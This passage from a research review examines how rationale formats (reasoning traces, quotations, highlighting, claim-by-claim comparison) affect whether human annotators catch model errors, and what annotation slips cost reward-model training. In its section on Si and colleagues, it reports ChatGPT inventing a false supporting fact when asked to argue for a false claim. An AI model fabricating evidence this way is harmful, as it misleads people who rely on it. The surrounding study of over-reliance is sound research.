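Chen and colleagues first asked nine experienced users to find and explain the errors in a trace. Three complained that such traces were too long or had no summary. Four couldn't connect conclusions to their premises when the model had branched off or corrected itself. One user started by considering whether the plan was reasonable, while another started by looking for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Some checked individual claims with a web search.

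The researchers then built ReasonDiag, a display that arranges all the steps along a line and draws arcs from each suspected error to the later steps that rely on it. Below this, a second view groups the steps into sections and links each conclusion to its premises. The original text is beside them. The system flags suspected errors by checking factual claims against web sources and testing inferences with a logic solver.

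Long traces make it harder to define which error a reader should find. A model may make a mistake and correct it twenty steps later, so the step is wrong but the answer may still be right. In one 97-step trace from the study, the model borrowed from the thousands in a column calculation but forgot to reduce the thousands digit. Some other wrong steps in that trace led only to another attempt. A reader who names one of those has located an error, but not the one that made the answer wrong. A test with long traces would have to specify which errors count.

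In another trace, about a baseball player's statistics, the model introduced a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later used it as an established fact, without any new evidence. The error could be the first guess or the later step where the model dropped the doubt. Links to a source might show whether the figure is right, but not which of the two steps to mark as the error.

Automatic flags are only a partial solution. Chen and colleagues tested them on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average, the system flagged 80% of the real errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were right. In four traces, fewer than one flag in ten was right. About 44% of the false flags arose because the system misjudged an earlier step and then flagged steps that relied on it. Annotators have to reject most of the flags, and those who accept them without checking will add false alarms to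 the feedback.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two traces. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for how clearly it showed errors spreading through the reasoning. The researchers didn't measure how many errors participants found with ReasonDiag or would have found in plain text, so their claim that it improves on plain text rests on participants' opinions. Finding the cause of an error was still hard. When a step had many links, one participant said, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

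Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty in *ReTrace*. They drew long traces as a graph, tried it with four experts, and dropped it because the crossing links gave no advantage over text that reads from left to right or top to bottom. Zhou and colleagues' graph had the best results of the four displays, but the solutions it showed had at most seven steps, so it may not work as well for a trace with a hundred.

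Instead of the graph, Felder and colleagues tested a timeline and a view of nested blocks, both with summaries written by a language model. Eighteen participants used both views and the raw text, with a different trace for each format. They judged whether the model's answer was correct about equally well with the raw text (17 of 18 participants were right), the blocks (17) and the timeline (16). The time they took didn't differ significantly either.

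The questions were too easy to reveal much of a difference. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the total of 72 is easy to work out without reading the trace. Participants described the model's strategy better with the two views, but the views already contained written summaries of it. Participants did not have to locate an injected error, so the study does not show whether either view would help an annotator find one.

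Many annotators may not have the full trace. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. Annotators cannot locate a wrong step that the summary leaves out, whatever format the summary takes.

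## Quotations and links to the source

An annotator who can't see how a model reasoned can still check its answer against the source. Without a quotation, an annotator checking the claim that Astarte revived Eshmun has to read the passage until they find the revival. A quotation lets them go straight to the marked sentence and compare it with the claim. They then have to check whether the quotation is in the source, whether it supports the model's inference, and whether the model left out something decisive.

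### A genuine quotation that misleads

A rationale can quote its source accurately, draw an inference that the quoted words support, and still be wrong. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) includes the question of how many teams are in baseball's National League. Suppose that a model quotes only part of a sentence from the Wikipedia passage, "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", and infers that the answer is 30 (the quotation was shortened for this example). The full sentence also covers the American League and gives 15 teams for each, so the right answer is 15.

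A program can confirm that the words are genuine by searching for them. A person has to read the quotation to judge the inference, and read past its end to discover the omission. The quotation doesn't speed up that last check and may even discourage it, because the annotator already has a sentence that seems to settle the question.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports that a system answered a question about Indian law by quoting "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from an exam question, which listed the statement for students to judge true or false. The researchers found only three such errors in 1,383 citations from answers made of quotations. But they started from citations that annotators had already marked as faulty, so the count misses any misleading quotation that the annotators accepted.

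### Marking the evidence in a passage

Eisenstein and colleagues measured what a quotation contributes by showing all raters the whole passage and highlighting the evidence for only some of them. They used 470 Quoref questions, half of which their systems had answered correctly. One group saw only the passage and the answer, a second also saw the model's excerpt highlighted, and a third saw both the highlighting and the bracketed additions. Without highlighting, raters took a median of 322 seconds for a set of five questions. Highlighting saved about 21 seconds, and highlighting with brackets saved about 36, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

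Highlighting also made raters slightly more accurate. By the study's estimate, someone who judged 75% of answers correctly without it would judge about 79% correctly with it, or 78% with brackets. Brackets had helped the researchers' question-answering system on Quoref, but they gave human raters no measurable advantage over plain highlighting. The raters had the whole passage and could work out who "the grieving goddess" was. Eisenstein and colleagues report a single effect for right and wrong answers together, so it is unclear whether highlighting made raters more likely to accept wrong answers.

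In *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), an explanation picks out one sentence that implies the answer and links phrases in it to phrases in the question that refer to the same thing. For a question about the number of seats in the University of Michigan's stadium, the explanation picks out "Its official capacity is 107,601" and links "Its" to the question's mention of the stadium.

The researchers showed 354 untrained raters a selection of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, each highlighted in its passage. About a third of the raters saw only this highlighting, a third also saw the supporting sentence highlighted, and the rest saw the links as well:

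| Highlighted in the passage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90.4% | about 55% |
| Answer and sentence | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| Answer, sentence and links | 90.6% | 50.3% |

(The 55% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 67.5%.)

The researchers had told the raters that the system was wrong about half the time, yet every group accepted at least half of the wrong answers. Highlighting the sentence and the links lowered this share by about 5 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). The evidence for highlighting only the sentence is weaker (p = 0.08). Raters who saw the links accepted fewer answers overall, so some of the improvement may come from general suspicion. The researchers made the explanations by hand to imitate a model that reasons in this way, and a real model might highlight less helpful phrases.

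Compared with highlighting only the sentence, the links improved raters' accuracy by 3.0 points when the system had confused one thing with another, which is the kind of error they should help with most. They also improved accuracy by 2.1 points when the sentence was about the right thing but didn't answer the question, so the benefit was hardly specific to the first kind of error.

### When the quotation is all there is

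González and colleagues tested people who could see or hear only the evidence that the system presented, along with the title of the Wikipedia article. They divided 525 crowd workers into seven groups, and each worker judged 40 answers, half of them right. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Those who heard only the answer were right 57.2% of the time. Other groups also heard how confident the model was, and some received evidence in addition to the confidence score:

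| Shown or read out with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 68.1% | about 76% | 40% |
| Confidence and a sentence, spoken | 75.6% | about 85% | 34% |
| Confidence and a sentence, written | 74.7% | about 81% | 32% |
| Confidence and a paragraph, written | 77.6% | about 85% | 30% |

(The figures for right answers follow from the other two columns.)

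Here the quotation helped people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The effect was larger than in Lamm and colleagues' QED study, perhaps because the quotation gave people evidence they didn't otherwise have, while the QED raters could always read the passage.

A longer quotation gives the reader a better chance of noticing an omission, but it takes longer to read. On screen, people spent a median of 16.1 seconds on each question with a paragraph and 10.4 seconds with a sentence. Their accuracy was 3 points higher with the paragraph, a difference that could easily be chance. When a voice read the paragraph aloud, accuracy fell to 70.4%, significantly lower than with a spoken sentence. A listener can't skim a paragraph or easily go back to the part that matters.

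Participants could have avoided most of the mistakes without reading further. Between 60% and 65% involved evidence that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and quoted a genuine sentence about his birth name and religious order that didn't mention adoption. Another 30–35% involved misleading similarities in wording, as in the baseball example. Participants in that example received the whole sentence, including the 15 teams in each league, and many still accepted 30 as the answer.

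González and colleagues removed the questions on which the model gave the right answer with irrelevant evidence. This made it unusually safe to reject an answer whose quotation didn't support it. An annotator who applied the same rule to ordinary model outputs would also reject some right answers.

### Links for single facts

A quotation of a dozen words rarely occurs twice in a source, so it is easy to trace. A number is harder to trace, because 30 might be one basketball player's points and another's minutes. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a model write the names of data fields, such as `visitor.city`, in place of values from a table. A program then filled in the values, and readers could point at one to see which field it came from. The model chose the right field more than 99% of the time. When a program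 instead searched the table for matching values after the text was complete, it found the right field less than half the time.

Sixty people recruited through Prolific then checked summaries of basketball games against the statistics. Each checked two summaries with links and two without. To make a faulty summary, the researchers replaced one reference with another whose value was within two units of the right one, so the wrong number was in the table but belonged to a different entry.

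Links reduced the average checking time by 20% and made people 5% more confident in their judgements, but people were no more likely to find the errors. The sample was small, with about 60 judgements of faulty summaries in each condition, so the study could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points in error-finding. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also warn that the words around a correct reference may be wrong. To give an invented example, a summary might link a player's 30 points to the right field and then call them a season record.

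*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) adds links of this kind to chains of thought. In highlighted chain of thought, the model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags. Each pair appears on screen in the same colour. The highlights reduced the average time people took to check an answer from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds. Under a time limit, participants recognised right answers more accurately with highlights, but the highlights also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right.

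This could happen with the bathroom problem. Suppose the model writes "20 tiles × 6 inches = 120 inches, or 12 feet", with the 20 and the 6 in the same colours as in the question (a constructed example). The colours show where both numbers came from, but the mistake is in the conversion to feet, which isn't highlighted. A hurried reader may take the matching colours as a sign that someone has checked the whole line.

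Highlights can also hide an omission, because the model selects which facts to mark. One of Nguyen and colleagues' questions asks for the maximum of an expression but adds a condition that makes it zero. A plain chain of thought did not use the condition, while the highlighted version marked and used it. If the model had not marked the condition, every highlight in the reasoning could still have matched the question.

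The highlighted format also makes the models more accurate, by an average of 2.6 points on arithmetic tasks. Annotators would therefore see somewhat fewer wrong answers but might accept a larger share of them. This could be a bad tradeoff for a developer who collects feedback to find the model's mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in a study that appeared at a conference in March 2026 and shares an author with the highlighting study. People located errors more often in colour-coded interactive text than in plain text. The display had other features besides colour, so the study isn't a replication. Participants also had to name the faulty step whenever they judged a solution incorrect, which may have made them read the working more closely than if they had only had to judge the answer.

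### What rewording costs and what quotation leaves out

Worledge and colleagues measured how much harder a claim is to check when the model puts it in its own words, which none of these other experiments does. They produced several answers to each question, some closer to the source than others. A quoted answer joins quotations with few other words. A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations and is supposed to keep all the information. Freer answers can also drop details, draw conclusions or add new claims. Thirty-one annotators judged whether the citations for each sentence supported everything in it.

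Annotators took over 40% longer with paraphrased sentences than with quoted ones, and about three times as long with the freest answers. The paraphrased sentences had only slightly more citations (1.33 on average, compared with 1.19), so most of the extra time probably came from the rewording. With a quotation, the annotator only has to consider whether the context changes its meaning, but with a paraphrase they also have to decide whether the new words mean the same as the old ones. One answer described a joint at "a coxal bone of the pelvis" and cited a page that mentioned only "the hip", so an annotator has to know some anatomy to judge the citation.

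These times don't show how often the annotators judged correctly. González and colleagues provide some evidence on accuracy, because one of their groups heard a summary written by the researchers instead of a quoted sentence. Accuracy was 71.3% with the summary and 75.6% with the quotation, although the two were about the same length. The summary also contained more information, so the rewording may not be the only reason for the difference.

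Answers made up only of quotations also have drawbacks. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave their nationalities, Argentine and British, but never stated that the answer was no. Worledge and colleagues examined 40 quoted answers to questions of this type that annotators had rated below the top score for usefulness, and 21 had this fault. Even when an explanation was meant for a third-grader, quoted answers kept words such as "bicameral". Quoted answers were also longer, averaging 57 words, compared with 33 for answers that could condense the source and draw conclusions. Checking a whole quoted answer may therefore save less time than the figures for single sentences suggest.

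The same limits affect rationales. A reader given two quotations about Eshmun's goddess still has to work out how they connect. The model also can't quote the vitamin D abstract to show that a control group was missing, because no sentence in the abstract says so.

### Which part of the annotated report has been tested

An annotated report avoids these limits by putting a free-text inference next to each quotation. The model can name Astarte or point out the missing control group, and the annotator can still start checking from a marked place in the source. But the inference may not follow from the quoted phrase, as in the Eshmun report.

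Malaviya and colleagues tested the annotated report only as a whole, but other researchers have tested quotations separately. Eisenstein and colleagues found that highlighted excerpts saved raters time and made them slightly more accurate. González and colleagues found that a quoted sentence helped participants more than a confidence score alone.

There is much less evidence on adding an inference to a quotation. Eisenstein and colleagues' brackets and Lamm and colleagues' links add only a limited kind of inference, that two phrases refer to the same thing. The brackets brought no measurable benefit over highlighting alone. The links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 2.6 points compared with highlighting the sentence, but also reduced acceptance of right answers by 1.8 points. Both results are weak evidence about a free-text inference from a medical abstract, which may require the reader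 to weigh several findings. González and colleagues' summaries were free text, but replaced the quotation instead of accompanying it.

In the repair experiment, subquestions were the format most like an annotated report without quotations. After correction, annotated reports led to more right answers on PubMedQA than subquestions did, but the difference could be due to chance. A direct test would show annotators the same rationale with only its quotations, with only its inferences, and with both. Some rationales should pair a genuine quotation with a wrong inference, because the quotation could either help the annotator catch the mistake or make the inference look better supported than it is.

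## Ease, preference and trust compared with performance

Annotators found markup-and-mask the easiest format to comment on, but their comments on it rarely led to correct answers. In a second study, Malaviya and colleagues asked annotators how well each format helped them understand the model's reasoning and how much it led them to trust the answer. Forty annotators rated rationales for Quoref questions and 44 for PubMedQA questions. The researchers used only questions that the system had answered correctly with all five formats, so every answer the annotators saw was correct.

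Annotators marked each rationale as very beneficial, a bit beneficial or not beneficial at all for understanding. They rated trust on a four-option scale, from "very likely" to trust the answer to "not likely at all". The best-rated formats were annotated reports and plans on Quoref, and annotated reports and subquestions on PubMedQA. The researchers present these ratings as charts and report no significance tests, so the differences between formats could be smaller than they look.

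Annotators also rated how important five properties of a rationale were to them, on a scale from 1 to 5:

- attribution, meaning quotations from the passage
- depth of reasoning
- reasoning in sequence
- strictness, meaning well-defined steps with fixed kinds of input and output
- conciseness

Annotators valued attribution and depth most, and depth especially for the medical questions. Malaviya and colleagues conclude that quotations are "essential" to users, but the format ratings don't fully support this. Subquestions were among the two best-rated formats on PubMedQA even though they contain no quotations, while markup-and-mask, which is nearly all quotation, wasn't in the top two on either dataset.

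Annotators also didn't have to choose between properties when rating their importance. They could give both depth and conciseness a 5, although a rationale can seldom have much of both. The sliders started at 3, so anyone who left them there pulled the averages towards the middle.

### Trust when every answer is right

Like the trust ratings that Lim and colleagues collected, these can't reveal over-reliance, because every answer was right. A format that led people to believe anything would get the highest possible rating. Suppose that annotators judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each of two formats (the figures are constructed):

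| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers they trust | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers they trust | 70 | 30 |
| Difference | 10 | 50 |

On correct answers alone, the two formats tie at 80%. But if the system gets 70 out of 100 answers right, about the same rate as with annotated reports on PubMedQA, annotators would accept 21 of the 30 wrong answers with format A and only 9 with format B.

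Adding wrong answers to the study helps only if the researchers report trust in them separately. Across all 200 answers, average trust in format A is 75%. If people trusted 95 right answers and 55 wrong ones with another format, the average would be the same, but the difference between the two counts would be 40 instead of 10.

The choice of questions also favors some formats. Decision trees led to wrong answers on more than half of the medical questions, and the study excluded all of those questions. Its ratings therefore don't cover wrong answers, which someone reading medical decision trees would see most often.

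### Explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims were true. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, either without help or with one of four kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. The table splits the claims by that verdict for every group, including those who never saw it:

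| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people did about as well with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed much that needed checking. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

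If *a* is the share of claims that the model gets right, the explanation and the passages lead to equal accuracy when

$$0.87a+0.35(1-a)=0.79a+0.54(1-a)$$

which gives an *a* of about 0.70. Below that, people do better with the passages. A developer who collects feedback in order to find the model's mistakes has reason to prefer the passages even above it. The 35% is a rough figure, though, since 16 people with about four wrong explanations each make only some 70 judgements.

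The participants who saw both the passages and the explanation were in much the same position as Malaviya and colleagues' annotators, who also had the source. These participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they evidently read some of the passages, but they still accepted 57% of the wrong explanations. Having the source therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use it to catch the model's errors.

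Showing people arguments for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance, but they also accepted fewer correct verdicts. ChatGPT could argue for a false claim by making things up. When asked to support the claim that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers, it stated that he does. He ranks fifth, but some participants believed the false argument.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated explanations from links to sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Theta gave either a bare answer or one with an explanation, with links, or with both. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7:

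| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Justification, right answers | Justification, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones even without an explanation, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

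Kim and colleagues found that explaining right answers raised agreement by 11 points and more than doubled the rating for justification, which would have looked like a success if they had shown only right answers. But participants gave explanations of wrong answers almost the same rating (5.51, against 5.52 for right answers). They were also slightly more confident after reading an explanation of a wrong answer (5.47 on a seven-point scale) than of a right one (5.26). These opinions resemble those Malaviya and colleagues collected, and in this study they did not indicate whether the answer was right.

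Across right and wrong answers together, the explanations didn't lower accuracy, which was 47.7% with an explanation and 44.5% with only the answer. Accuracy was 52.6% with links, which increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so links from a chatbot that cites poor sources might not help as much.

### What helps people reject a wrong answer

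Readers can sometimes spot a wrong explanation because it contradicts itself. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants agreed with them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent ones. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who had both the passages and the explanation mostly relied on the passages when they rejected a wrong explanation. Those who had only the explanation most often rejected it because of a contradiction (41%).

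This is an argument for formats that show the facts behind an inference, since readers can't notice a contradiction between facts they can't see. The argument is limited, though, because most of Theta's wrong explanations were consistent, and most people accepted even the inconsistent ones.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an explanation cause over-reliance. Participants checked single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's language model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people. One group had no help, and most of the others saw different combinations of parts of the assistant's output.

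The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right for 60.5% of them. When it was right, people who saw the search results and quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, so the quotations did not make people less accurate.

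Adding the reasoning and the verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the assistant was right. Where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help, even though the display warned them that the evidence and summary could mislead. Neither the verdict alone nor the reasoning without a verdict significantly reduced accuracy. An annotator who reads a rationale together with the model's answer sees both the reasoning and the verdict.

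One of these figures seems to be wrong. Jain and colleagues report that unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time overall, but accuracies of 71.3% and 61.5% would put the overall figure at about 67%. If the error is in the 71.3%, it should be about 74%, and the quotations raised accuracy by 5 points instead of 8.

The same pool of people later repeated the task after more practice. Their accuracy without help on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy overall. A format that suits new annotators may therefore need replacing after a few months.

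Another approach is to let people do part of the reasoning themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports on 122 items for which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The paper interprets this gap as over-reliance, but people did no worse for seeing the two answers, even when the model was wrong.

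Other participants answered smaller questions that made up the task and didn't see the model's answers directly. This removed the gap, but when the model was right, their accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with the two answers and about 8 points lower than with no help. Malaviya and colleagues' subquestions come with the model's answers already filled in, so they may not protect people from over-reliance in the same way.

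### What a preference measures

It might still be true that people prefer the formats in which they catch more mistakes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to decide whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI made a recommendation and supported it either with a list of ingredients it had recognised or with four photographs of meals it considered similar. The same 65 people used both kinds of explanation:

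| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Chose it as their overall preference | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. An experimenter who tested only correct recommendations would have seen higher trust in the lists, no significant loss of accuracy, and so no reason to avoid them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and accepted the recommendation instead.

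They also asked 183 people to predict what the AI would decide, and this time 62% preferred the similar meals. So the preference depended on what people had to do with the explanation. They had to study it to predict the AI's decision, but could ignore it when judging a meal. The annotators who rated Malaviya and colleagues' formats also had to pay attention to each rationale, because rating it was their task. They might have preferred other formats if they had been asked to judge answers quickly or look for mistakes.

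In the error-finding study by Lim and colleagues, too, the format with the most votes wasn't the one in which people located errors best.

A person's choice between two rationales doesn't show what they liked about the one they chose. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried to work this out from existing human choices between pairs of model responses. They used 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a platform where users compare two models' answers, and 80 questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Three language models scored the rationales on 12 attributes. The researchers then trained a program to predict the human choices from those scores and calculated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

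Correctness, plausibility and completeness influenced preferences the most overall. A plausible rationale is one that sounds right, whether or not it is true, so people can prefer a rationale both for being true and for seeming true. Most answers that seem true are true, but a well-disguised mistake also seems true, and developers need human feedback most on mistakes of this kind.

The ranking of attributes is less certain than this suggests. When the three lead authors scored a sample themselves, plausibility was among the top five attributes on Chatbot Arena but not on MT-Bench. Their MT-Bench scores also implied that people preferred rationales less consistent with the information in the question, which is hard to believe and may be noise. People had also chosen between whole responses, so correctness could matter mainly because they wanted the right final answer. Li and colleagues didn't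 test whether anyone had checked the reasoning.

### The case for ratings

Malaviya and colleagues' trust ratings are relevant to under-reliance, which means rejecting a right answer, although they can't detect over-reliance. An annotator who rejects a right answer sends the model a correction it doesn't need. Under-reliance is common. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants rejected about a third of the right answers that came with neither an explanation nor links. Annotated reports have an advantage if they make people more willing to accept right answers without also making them accept more wrong ones.

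Ratings may also indicate whether people will read a rationale at all. Despite criticizing such ratings, Buçinca and colleagues grant that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants were right 60.1% of the time when they opened at least one link and 49.2% when they opened none, although careful people may open more links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, so even an excellent source could not have helped them.

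The annotators in the repair experiment spent more than half an hour on the five rationales for a single question. If they find a format tedious, they may start to skim or leave for other work. Their departure would be a significant loss if practice improves people as much as it seems to have in Jain and colleagues' study, where unassisted accuracy rose by 7.6 points, though some of that rise could come from weaker participants dropping out. Ratings are an easy way to detect such problems early, but a developer can also record how long annotators spend on each rationale, whether they open the source, and how many come back.

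Ratings can help measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, provided they rate both. When Theta gave both an explanation and links, participants rated the justification at 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones, but with the explanation alone they gave both the same rating. Malaviya and colleagues could have asked their two questions, about understanding and trust, of annotators who saw a mix of right and wrong answers without being told which were which. The formats with the widest gap in trust between right and wrong answers would then be preferable, even if their average trust rating was lower.

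## Preference labels, step labels and reward models

Developers mostly use human feedback to train a reward model, which then scores answers that no person has read. The format of a rationale can affect this training by changing how often annotators pick the better answer. It can also determine whether they can label a whole answer, a single claim or one step.

### What an error in a label costs

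Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the chance that A is chosen is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. In training, developers adjust the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

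Annotators also make slips, for example because they skim. Let *p* be the probability above for someone who reads both answers carefully, and let *q* be the chance that the recorded label matches that careful choice. The label then favours A with probability

$$P(\text{label}=A)=qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

Every label is a careful choice when *q* is 1, but when *q* is 0.5 the labels are random and the reward model can learn nothing from them.

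When the probability *q* that a label is right is between 0.5 and 1, wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. If *q* is 0.6, 40 out of 100 labels are wrong and cancel 40 of the right ones, leaving a net signal of 20. In general, the signal is 2*q* − 1 per label. The random scatter of the labels doesn't shrink with the signal, so a signal half as strong requires four times as many labels. For two answers of nearly equal quality, the information one label gives about the difference in score (its Fisher information) is (2*q* − 1)²/4, compared with 1/4 for a label without slips.

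### Comparing two answers claim by claim

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people choose better between two answers when a program splits both into single claims. GPT-4 divides each sentence into statements that each contain one piece of information, adding as few new words as possible. For example, a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films becomes separate claims about the acting, the writing and the directing. Claims less relevant to the question appear in paler grey. Lines labelled with a keyword connect similar claims in the two answers, and the full texts stay visible on either side.

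The 160 participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific. Each chose the more helpful answer in five pairs shown with DxHF and five shown as plain text. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with human preference labels. Participants agreed with those labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with plain text (p = 0.029), and took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. When Shi and colleagues excluded participants who rated their certainty at the top of the scale, the gain in agreement rose to 6.4 percentage points.

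To see whether the extra time pays off, suppose for the moment that these percentages are the values of *q*:

| | Plain text | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| 2*q* − 1 | 0.232 | 0.326 |
| (2*q* − 1)² | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Labels that equal one label without slips | 19 | 9 |

A gain of less than five points nearly doubles the information in each label, because both figures are so close to a coin toss. If an ordinary comparison takes *t* seconds, the two interfaces yield the same information per second when

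$$\frac{0.0538}{t}=\frac{0.1063}{t+18}$$

which gives a *t* of about 18 seconds. DxHF is the better use of an annotator's time whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than that. It probably does, since Shi and colleagues left out answers of fewer than five sentences and people had to read two. If an ordinary comparison takes a minute, an hour with DxHF yields about one and a half times as much information as an hour with plain text.

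This result depends on the size of the gain, though. If DxHF raised agreement by only one point, the extra time would be worthwhile only if an ordinary comparison took at least about 100 seconds. The gain was measured on only ten pairs of answers, and one or two of them could have produced much of it. Shi and colleagues also had no group that spent another 18 seconds on the plain text, so some of the gain may come from slower reading. In a separate test with 36 people, agreement was 66.7% with all the features, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the grey shading. Each figure comes from 108 judgements, too few to distinguish these differences from chance.

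The calculation also assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions and independent of each other. The second assumption often fails. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) reports that annotators for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, but a person who misread one answer may have got all eight of its pairs wrong. OpenAI's researchers kept all the pairs from one question together as a single unit in training, because the correlated pairs would otherwise have led to overfitting.

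The reference labels are a further complication, because people chose those too. Suppose that a careful choice agrees with the reference label with probability *s*. If slips have nothing to do with those disagreements, the measured agreement *a* satisfies

$$2a-1=(2q-1)(2s-1)$$

The unknown factor 2*s* − 1 is the same for both interfaces and cancels in the comparison, so the break-even time stays at about 18 seconds. The true values of *q* would be higher than the measured ones. If *s* were 0.8, they would be about 69% for plain text and 77% for DxHF.

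This doesn't hold if DxHF made people better at matching the original annotators' preferences without making them read more carefully. Shi and colleagues didn't train a reward model on either set of labels, so a gain from the extra information is still a prediction.

### Mistakes that annotators share

More labels reduce the effect of random errors, which eventually cancel out, but not the effect of an error that most annotators make in the same direction. Suppose that two answers are equally good but one has its key phrases in bold, and 60% of annotators prefer the bold one. The 95% interval for the share that prefers bold runs from about 50% to 70% with 100 labels, and from 59% to 61% with 10,000. With more labels, the reward model learns the mistaken preference for bold with more confidence.

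The interface itself can introduce such a mistake. Every DxHF user sees the answers split into the same claims, with the same grey shading. If GPT-4 drops a qualification from a claim, or a program fades the one sentence that matters, many annotators will miss it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF might add bias, and they kept the full answers visible for this reason. They also consider it poorly suited to judging the tone or coherence of a whole text. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the full answers.

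The format of a rationale carries the same risk. If quotation marks make a wrong inference look supported, they do so for most readers, so hiring more readers won't correct the error.

### Whole answers, sentences and steps

A preference label applies to an entire answer, even if only one clause is wrong. To label anything smaller, annotators have to agree where one unit ends and the next begins. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers highlight errors in paragraph-length answers. Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward model for facts on whole sentences.

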